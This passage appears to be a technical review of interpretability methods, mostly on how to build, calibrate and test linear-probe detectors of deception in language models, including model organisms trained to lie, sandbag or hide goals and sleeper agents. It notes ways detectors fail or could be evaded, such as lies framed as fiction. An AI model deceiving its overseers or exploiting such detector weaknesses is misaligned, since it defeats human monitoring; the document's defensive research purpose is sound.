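The study's main finding is that the units selected for different kinds of agreement overlap. Agreement is the matching of forms in phrases such as "the keys are", "these keys" and "the girls saw themselves". The units selected for one kind overlapped by 15% to 23% with those for other kinds, but by only 6% to 8% with those for unrelated grammatical phenomena. This suggests that models use some of the same units for different kinds of agreement. A stronger test would remove the units selected for phrases like "the keys are" and measure how much worse the model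 gets at phrases like "these keys" and at grammar that doesn't involve agreement.

### Double dissociation

If removing a set of units harms grammar more than arithmetic, the units may be specialized for grammar, or grammar may just be more fragile. Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses one ability but keeps another and a second patient shows the reverse, because a difference in fragility can't explain both patients.

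For a language model, the researcher selects one set of units for each of two concepts, removes each set in turn, and tests both abilities every time. Write D(A, b) for the damage that removing the units for concept A does to the ability for concept B. A double dissociation requires both

D(A, a) − D(A, b) > 0

D(B, b) − D(B, a) > 0

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, applied this test to Chinese and English in 17 models. They ranked units by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, removed the top units for one language, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting new sentences in each. Removing the Chinese units harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Removing the English units harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. Here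 are the results for two of the models:

| Model | Chinese units: damage to Chinese minus damage to English | English units: damage to English minus damage to Chinese | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8 | −4.2 | 4.6 |

The sum is the interaction between the units removed and the language tested, and it was significantly positive in all 17 models. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, removing the "English" units harmed Chinese more than English, possibly because Chinese is more fragile in that model. If fragility adds as much to the first difference as it subtracts from the second, it cancels in the sum. A positive sum is then evidence that the two sets of units do different things, but reporting only the sum would hide the fact that removing the "English" units did not harm English more than Chinese.

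The result also depended on how the researchers ranked the units. When they ranked them by the difference in activation between the languages, as a localizer does, each half of the dissociation held in seven of the nine models. Ranking by activation rather than by estimated effect made English look easier to localize and Chinese harder.

Han and colleagues found a clearer double dissociation in their larger models, using 46 tasks in four domains. To disable the neurons selected for one task, they replaced those neurons' activations with activations from a version of the problem with a different answer, then tested the model on the other tasks. Disabling language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks but by less than 0.5 points on tasks in other domains. For formal reasoning, such as arithmetic and logic, the drops were 32.0 and 3.0 points. The separation was weaker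 for social reasoning, at 7.9 and 2.0 points.

Tasks in one domain may share vocabulary as well as a kind of reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning, so shared topic words are an unlikely explanation for the original divisions between them. Shared answers are harder to rule out. Neurons that help write numbers could affect many arithmetic tasks, and GPT-2 is a weak test of this because a model that can't solve the tasks writes few correct answers.

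Researchers can also search directly for damage that has a particular effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for damage that would imitate two human disorders, Broca's aphasia, which breaks grammar, and Wernicke's aphasia, which leaves speech incoherent. Across 22 combinations of model and task, it produced Broca-like output in 15 and Wernicke-like output in 17. Guiding the search with a classifier of the model's output worked far more often than choosing components from statistics of ordinary text. But a search that keeps only damage with the desired effect can exaggerate how specific that effect is, just as a search for voxels can. Testing the same damage on new tasks would show whether it always harms grammar.

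### Steering needs a rival

Researchers usually compare a steered model with an unsteered one and with a model steered along a random direction. These baselines can show that a vector changes the output, but not that it controls the concept it is named after. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (October 2026), Xu and Sun proposed a stricter baseline, a vector built the same way for a rival concept.

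Their concepts were two ethical frameworks: Kantian deontology, which judges an act by whether it follows the right rule, and act utilitarianism, which judges it by how much welfare it brings about. They gave three models moral dilemmas with a neutral instruction to decide and explain, and again with an instruction to apply one of the frameworks. The difference in activations gave a vector for that framework. They then used the vectors to steer the models on eight new dilemmas, and another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for each kind of reasoning.

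Write K(k) for the Kantian score under the Kantian vector, K(u) for the same score under the utilitarian vector, and U(u) and U(k) for the corresponding utilitarian scores. The measure is

specificity = ½[K(k) − K(u) + U(u) − U(k)]

This measure of specificity is half of the interaction in a double dissociation, with steering in place of ablation. If both vectors make the model talk more about ethics, that shared effect largely cancels out. Xu and Sun set 1/12 (about 0.083) as the smallest useful difference and tested whether specificity was below it. If the test shows that it was, that is evidence that any specific effect is too small to be useful, which is a stronger result than failing to detect one.

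| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity when the prompt names the framework | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highest upper bound on specificity for any steering setup | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Vector pairs giving identical answers at the higher strength | 5% | 8% | 31% |

The prompts separated the frameworks almost completely, so the models could apply them and the scoring could distinguish them. Specificity fell below the threshold in every steering setup. A second judge from another company led to the same conclusions, although the two judges' Kantian scores agreed only weakly. Xu and Sun repeated the main comparison on 24 more dilemmas, and specificity was again below the threshold.

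The main weakness of this experiment is its low steering strength. Even the stronger setting changed the activations by only a sixth to a half as much as the instruction itself did on average. None of the vectors usefully raised its own framework's score on the new dilemmas. Two vectors with so little effect will look interchangeable even if they represent different concepts.

Follow-up tests at full and double the natural strength are more convincing. The framework vectors produced at most about a sixth of the separation that prompting did, and generally moved both scores in the same direction. At double strength, vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built with the same method, produced 25% to 40% of the effect of prompting and passed the test in all three models, so the test can detect a specific vector when there is one.

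The contrast set explains much of the failure. Both framework vectors used a neutral instruction as the baseline, so both included whatever changes when a model has to apply any ethical framework. The part that distinguished the two frameworks made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. Subtracting one framework's activations from the other's removes the shared part, as it does for positive and negative sentiment. At higher strengths, the resulting direction recovered 25% to 40% of the effect of prompting before answer quality fell too far.

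Comparisons between models also need equal steering strengths. Wu and colleagues first added unscaled concept vectors to Qwen3 models of different sizes, and larger models seemed easier to steer. But the vectors' lengths ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the models' own activations, so the models were steered at different relative strengths. When they scaled the vectors to each model and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, the trend was no longer significant, though the data were still compatible with a moderate increase.

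### When an effect has another cause

A vector can change a model's answers in the expected direction without representing the intended concept. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector to favor correct answers and added it to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favored whichever answer the model already leaned toward, even when that answer was wrong, so it seems to have strengthened the model's existing preference. On questions the model usually answers correctly, the vector would look exactly like a direction for correctness.

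A cue word can have a similar effect. Suppose a direction makes a model write "Wait", and the text after "Wait" usually corrects a mistake. Steering along that direction will produce more corrections even if it represents only the word. The reasoning feature that improved arithmetic while making answers much longer might work this way. A researcher could test this by preventing the model from writing the cue word during steering. If the corrections disappear, the direction probably works through the word.

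An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous. If two groups of units can each do a job alone, removing just one will have no effect, even though the model uses both. Hanna and colleagues therefore look for circuits that are sufficient as well as necessary. They keep a small set of connections intact, replace the activity in the rest of the model with activity from a different prompt, and check whether the model can still do the task. For each of ten tasks, they look for the smallest circuit that preserves at least 85% of performance.

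Circuits for different grammar and vocabulary tasks shared few connections, hardly more than they shared with circuits for reasoning and factual recall. Yet each circuit performed better on the other grammar and vocabulary tasks than on reasoning or recall. Two circuits can therefore have similar functions but mostly different connections, and a researcher who only compared lists of selected units would miss the similarity.

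For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the concept. Wu and colleagues could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of all 17 of their models with a linear probe. Someone who only wants the location can use that probe even if the model doesn't use the information. Likewise, a deception detector can be useful even if ablating the direction it reads leaves the model just as deceptive. Its developer needs to know how often it misses deception and how often it raises a false alarm, which an ablation doesn't measure.

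## Choosing baselines for a deception detector

The developer of a deception detector needs control prompts for three jobs. Training controls determine what the detector responds to, threshold controls determine how high a score must be to raise an alarm, and test controls determine the false-alarm rate the developer reports. A detector with excellent controls for one job can still fail because its controls for another are poor.

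### The same facts under two instructions

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a deception detector that many later researchers have copied or tested. The detector is a linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its training data pair the same factual statements with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person.

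The researchers insert a sentence such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal" as the model's reply, rather than having the model write one, and read the activations on all but the last five tokens. These tokens usually end before it is clear whether the sentence is true, so the probe must use the activations on the earlier tokens to identify which instruction the model received.

Each sentence appears under both instructions, so the contrast cancels out topic and wording and leaves whatever the instruction changes. That includes any intention to deceive, but also the effects of playing an unpleasant character and of having the word "dishonest" earlier in the text. Neither side contains fiction, computer code or an assistant's normal replies.

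Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the probe's threshold to allow 1% false positives on ordinary chat unrelated to deception. They tested the probe on a model that concealed insider trading, one that deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, and one that played a dishonest car salesman, among others. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still considered this insufficient as a robust defense, partly because the probe sometimes responded to text that was only about deception.

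The probe's detection rate depended on how the threshold was calculated. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute and found that the released code didn't match the published description. The code pooled the tokens from all the chat replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. The description implied averaging the scores within each reply and setting the threshold so that 1% of replies exceeded it. When they followed the description, the share of deceptive responses caught on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

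A few short replies with high scores could produce a gap like this. Suppose 980 chat replies have 300 tokens each and 20 have 10 tokens each. The short ones make up 2% of the replies but less than 0.1% of the tokens, so they hardly affect a threshold based on tokens. If they all score high, the detector will flag at least 2% of replies even though its developer believes the rate is 1%.

### Fiction, code and correct reasoning

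*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment showing that a baseline of ordinary chat can miss false alarms. A detector built on a similar contrast reliably separated requested lies from requested facts in Mistral-7B, but it also raised alarms when the model wrote stories, wrote working code or reasoned correctly.

Small changes to the prompt changed the detector's response. It responded much more to a program that printed "do as i say" ten times than to one that printed "hello world". It classified a subtraction problem about dollars as honest but responded to the same problem about "qubiots", an invented word. One plausible explanation is that the detector had learned to recognize the recall of familiar facts and classified everything else as a lie. Its training controls were all simple facts, so the training data would not have discouraged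 this.

Adding fiction to the controls fixed the detector's false alarms on fiction. Each lie in the new training set appeared twice, paired once with a fact and once with a piece of creative writing. But the detector still raised false alarms on code and reasoning.

The fix also worked only for a probe trained by logistic regression, and failed for a difference-of-means direction. The algebra for confounds may explain this failure. If half the controls and none of the targets are fiction, fiction enters the direction with a weight of −0.5. Stories differ from one-sentence lies in so many ways that this component can easily outweigh the one for lying. Logistic regression can give the features of fiction smaller weights, because it only has to put both kinds of control on the same side of the boundary.

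### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues tested which choices matter most when building a probe like this. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens used. Some pairs targeted one of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, forgery or white lies, while others expressed general honesty and dishonesty in different words.

| Choice | Share of the variance in AUROC |
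|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Training facts | 2.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

The instruction pair accounted for almost the same share in Llama-3.3-70B, 71.0%. These shares depend partly on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They tried dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers of Gemma, so the choice of layer might have accounted for more if they had tested a wider range. Still, a developer who collects thousands of new facts but keeps a single instruction pair would probably gain more from trying other instruction pairs.

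To test whether a better pair would help, Natarajan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one, using ten sets of honest and deceptive responses.

| How they chose the pair | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default pair from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.689 |
| Best average on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 deception types, chosen separately for each test set | 0.797 |

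A developer could follow the second procedure, because it uses examples set aside for making the choice. The third uses the test labels to make the choice, a form of double dipping, so 0.797 is a ceiling. Some of the test sets are also small enough for luck to matter. One has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses. If 16 useless probes gave independent scores on it, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.64 on average. The real probes' scores are strongly correlated, so luck inflates the best score by less than this.

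Luck doesn't explain all of the improvement. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of 16 probes on half of a test set, the same probe was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each type of deception. The probe designed for the type being tested beat the default in 12 of 16 cases, but it ranked among the top three in only eight. Choosing a probe by the type of deception therefore helps, but much less reliably than choosing it using the test set's labels.

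They recommend deciding which kinds of deception are most worrying and using probes matched to them. This makes sense for a developer with one specific concern. Running all 16 probes together, however, produces more false positives. If each has a 1% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, about 15% of honest responses will set off at least one. Correlated errors would lower that figure, but the developer would still need to set one threshold for the whole group.

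Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training pairs on 31 models and found no overall gain. Median balanced accuracy was 0.84 with the default pair and 0.81 with the new pairs, though accuracy rose sharply in some models and fell sharply in others. This is evidence against using the new pairs as a general upgrade. It provides little evidence about whether matching pairs to known types of deception helps, because they didn't do that matching.

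### Do the probes read intent?

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. Their main reason is that changing the instructions had a large effect and changing the facts had almost none.

That pattern would appear regardless of what the probes detect. The facts cancel by design, as the tasks did in Noël's evaluation-awareness directions, and the instructions change more than intent. Seven control pairs for behaviors such as joking, role-play and admitting ignorance provide better evidence. Scores from the probes for these pairs grouped separately from those of the deception probes, so the deception probes seem to share something beyond a reaction to unusual instructions.

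von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated some of the other possibilities. They had models answer factual questions as a helpful assistant and again as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this form, the instruction alone reveals which answers are false. They then placed both the true and the false answer after the same character instruction, which removes that clue.

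In another test, the true answer disobeyed the instructions and the false answer obeyed them. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer was "(13)", with the wrong brackets, and the false answer was "[11]", with the right ones. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training data for the probe | Different instructions | Same character instruction | Brackets test |
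|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kinds of statement, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The fall from 0.862 to 0.438 shows that the probe clearly doesn't track whether an answer is true. It doesn't refute the claim about intent, because a model playing a flat-earther may not intend to deceive anyone, and a probe that detects intent should then give both answers similar scores.

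The brackets test is harder to reconcile with intent, since neither answer involves deception. The instruction-pair probe usually rated the correct but disobedient answer as more deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues saw something similar when a model had to speak for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. The default probe flagged a truthful answer about Boeing's software problems as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

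The original contrast could have taught the probe this association. According to von Klinski and colleagues, its facts were all true, so a model under the dishonest instruction was always saying something it shouldn't. Cutting off the last five tokens would hide some of this mismatch. But the original contrast can't be the whole explanation, because the probe trained on true and false statements, without dishonest instructions, did even worse on the brackets test. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that safety training links honesty and obedience inside the model.

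The researchers' own probe, in the last row, uses a crossed design. Some of its training prompts tell the model to give the wrong answer, so answering truthfully means disobeying. Its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, because the training data removed that confound. The 0.976 on the character test is more impressive, since no flat-earthers or physicians appeared in training. There are probably more confounds to find, because in Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' confound tests but only 0.171 when the answers shared a character instruction.

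Testing directly for intent requires responses that people can confidently label as intentional deception, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough of them. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be following a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a swindler may be following instructions in what it takes to be fiction. A prompt can also change what the model believes, making an apparent lie sincere. In each case, the target prompts may not produce intentional deception, and better controls can't fix this.

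### Lies of other kinds

One partial solution is to look for lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, instead of deceptive intent. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) takes this approach and contains 72,863 honest and lying responses from four models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that probes trained on instruction pairs did little better than chance on most of these datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

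Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, show how much the results depend on the kind of lie. They tested Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four of the datasets, first with a probe trained on other examples of lying and then with a probe trained on half of the same dataset. These are the AUROCs about two-thirds of the way through the model:

| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same dataset |
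|---|---|---|
| A claim it has to convince the user of, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The activations contain information that separates the two classes in each dataset. That information could include confounds specific to the dataset, and the second probe also had the advantage of using the model's answer to a follow-up question. The right-hand column is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well a general lie detector could do.

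The last row has an obvious confound, since 125 of the 139 lies in the Llama version of that dataset are denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowing the answer would have an AUROC of 0.916. The benchmark's instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it rated the denials as more honest than the other replies. A probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer ranked the lies well, but none of the lies reached the threshold set on ordinary instructions. Ordinary instructions were therefore a poor control for setting the threshold for this kind of lie.

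To remove the wording confound, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They then built a direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, with the same denial inserted after each one. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, the best of the six detectors they compared caught 47% of the lies in the benchmark.

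The labels in Liars' Bench are also uncertain. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answer key for the hazardous multiple-choice questions, and its judgments differed from the key for 34% of the responses labeled as lies. If the key is wrong, a response labeled as a lie may be correct.

### Lies that training put there

Cooney and colleagues built two testbeds. In the first, prompts give models many reasons to lie about trivia they know. The second uses 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. For example, one fabricates citations and denies it, and another believes the user is a woman and denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

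The controls for the model organisms are well chosen. They are questions in the same format about things the model has no reason to hide, such as the user's age or hair color. A detector that responds to any question about secrets will raise false alarms on these questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on prompted lies | Balanced accuracy on model organisms | AUROC on model organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
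| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The instruction-pair probe still ranked many of the trained lies above the honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold was in the wrong place. The prompted lies also had an easier baseline. Each lie came with an instruction that encouraged lying, and each control came with one that encouraged honesty, which closely resembles the contrast the probe was trained on. In a follow-up experiment, the probe did no better than chance even when a prompt told the model to hide the user's gender, so the organisms' training isn't the only reason for the drop.

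Broader training data can help considerably. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, most of them with a crossed design. In this design, the model first gives an honest or a deceptive answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the model says yes or no.

| First answer | "Yes, I did" | "No, I didn't" |
|---|---|---|
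| Honest | True | False |
| Deceptive | False | True |

The label depends on the combination, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing the word "yes" alone or the earlier lie alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the two classes and controlled for transcript length.

The resulting probes worked well on tasks unlike their training data. The best probe detected AI agents secretly pursuing a second task while working on an assigned one with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. The probes also detected whether a model was lying when it denied having a hidden goal, with an AUROC of at least 0.90 for five of eight model organisms. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues.

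Some of this improvement must come from things other than the controls, since Hollinsworth and colleagues also used larger probes that read several layers and kept only lies that a monitor could recognize from the model's reasoning. A much simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying when asked, did about as well on the hidden goals. Their best results on agents used a threshold set on the test episodes. Long honest episodes caused false alarms until the researchers asked a more specific follow-up question, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

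A probe can also be made to transfer better without more data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes a method that first finds the main directions in which the training activations vary. A language model then reads examples from each direction and picks the directions that seem to represent deception in general. For insider trading, training the probe on only those directions closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the test data, but for deliberate underperformance it closed 25%.

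### True statements that deceive

A lie detector can miss deception that contains no lie. In an American perjury case, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested truth probes on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. For instance, a model could mislead a user who asks what a hippopotamus eats by saying that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Berger trained one set of probes on isolated statements and another on statements that followed a question. The table shows how many answers of each type the probes flagged.

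| Model and training text | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, isolated statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama, questions and answers | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma, isolated statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, questions and answers | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral, isolated statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral, questions and answers | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

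Probes trained on dialogue caught more misleading truths and raised fewer false alarms in all three models. Berger also tested those probes on dialogue, so the better test format may explain part of the improvement.

The Mistral probe responds more strongly to misleading truths than to lies, so it may have learned to detect replies that don't fit the question, such as a reply about predators to a question about hippopotamuses. A researcher could test this by adding honest replies that miss the point, such as one where the model misreads the question and truthfully describes where hippopotamuses live. If the probe flags these as often as the misleading answers, it detects irrelevance. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately leave misleading truths out of their definition, so a developer who needs to catch misleading truths can't rely on the results for false statements.

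### What developers report

Anthropic's 2024 post on probes that catch sleeper agents studied Anthropic models that researchers had trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. Each experiment used one labeled dataset to find the direction and another to test it. One version used a single contrast between answering "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?". This contrast worked for the sleeper agents, but it wasn't a general lie detector. When von Klinski and colleagues tried it on their characters with false beliefs, its AUROC was 0.549, close to chance.

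Cooney and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes experiments with interpretability methods during the model's alignment assessment. False alarms are less of a problem in such an assessment because researchers can investigate each finding. A detector that screens every response to every user needs a much lower false alarm rate.

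### One deceptive response in 10,000

When deception is rare, a detector needs a very low false-positive rate for most of its alarms to be correct. Suppose a model deceives in one response out of 10,000, and a detector catches 97% of those responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million responses, 100 are deceptive and 999,900 are honest. The detector catches 97 of the deceptive ones and flags 9,999 of the honest ones, so about 1% of its alarms are correct.

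Now suppose a tenth of the traffic is fiction, and the detector's false-positive rate is 20% on fiction and still 1% on everything else. Fiction then produces 20,000 false alarms.

| Traffic, per million responses | Deceptive responses caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives throughout | 97 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| A tenth is fiction with 20% false positives | 97 | 28,999 | 0.3% |

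The share of alarms that are correct depends much more on the false-positive rate than on how many deceptive responses the detector catches. If the detector caught only 73% of the deceptive responses, as in the corrected role-playing test, 0.7% of the alarms in the first row would be correct. If it caught the original 97%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need to test about 30,000 honest responses and get no alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

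The detector can still be useful as a first filter. Suppose a slower reviewer, a person or a stronger model, confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. In the first row, that leaves 87 real cases and about 100 false ones, so nearly half of the confirmed cases are correct. When the traffic includes fiction, the reviewer has to read almost three times as many responses, and only 23% of the confirmed cases are correct. These figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, so a reviewer who also confuses fiction with deception would do worse.

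A separate, higher threshold for fiction could bring the false-positive rate back to 1%. But the detector would then miss more deception inside stories, and a model could evade it by presenting a lie as fiction.

Long tasks make false alarms more likely. If an honest agent takes 50 steps and the detector checks each one with a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%, assuming the errors are independent. The developer should therefore report the false-positive rate for whole tasks as well as for single steps.

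### A checklist

1. Define the deception and check that the targets contain it. The developer should decide whether misleading truths, role-play and reflexive falsehoods count. For lies, the model should give the correct answer when it has no reason to lie, and someone should check the answer key.

2. Cross deception with its likely confounds in the training data. True and false statements should both appear under instructions to be honest and instructions to lie, in affirmative and negated form, and in obedient and disobedient replies. Several wordings of each instruction are better than one. Fiction, code and correct reasoning belong among the training controls if the detector will see them in use.

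3. Set the threshold on a random sample of real traffic. It should come from the same model and use the same system prompt and the same way of averaging tokens as the finished detector. A small sample gives a rough threshold. With 1,000 responses, a 1% threshold rests on only ten of them, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. For a threshold as strict as 0.01%, someone also has to read the highest-scoring responses, because real deception could make up a large part of the top 0.01%.

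4. Test on hard negatives that the developer left out of training. Good candidates are stories about liars, summaries of fraud trials, honest statements of ignorance, truthful answers that break a formatting rule, and honest replies that miss the question. At least one whole type should be new to the detector, since the 2024 fix for fiction didn't carry over to code or reasoning.

5. Report results for each type of traffic. For chat, fiction, code, role-play and agent tasks, the developer should give the share of the traffic, the false-positive rate, the share of deceptive responses caught and the number of examples behind each figure. These should come from data that played no part in choosing the probe or the threshold. An estimate of how many alarms will be correct also needs an assumed rate of deception, and it helps to show the result for several rates.

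6. Decide in advance when to rebuild. A new model version or further training changes the activations, so the developer should repeat every test. So should a new system prompt, a new product, or a fresh sample of traffic in which the false-positive rate has clearly risen. If the detector still ranks deceptive responses above honest ones, a new threshold may be enough. If the ranking has deteriorated, or if someone finds a kind of deception that the detector misses, it needs new training data. The developer should also rebuild and retest it after using its scores to train the model, because the model may have learned to deceive without raising the score.
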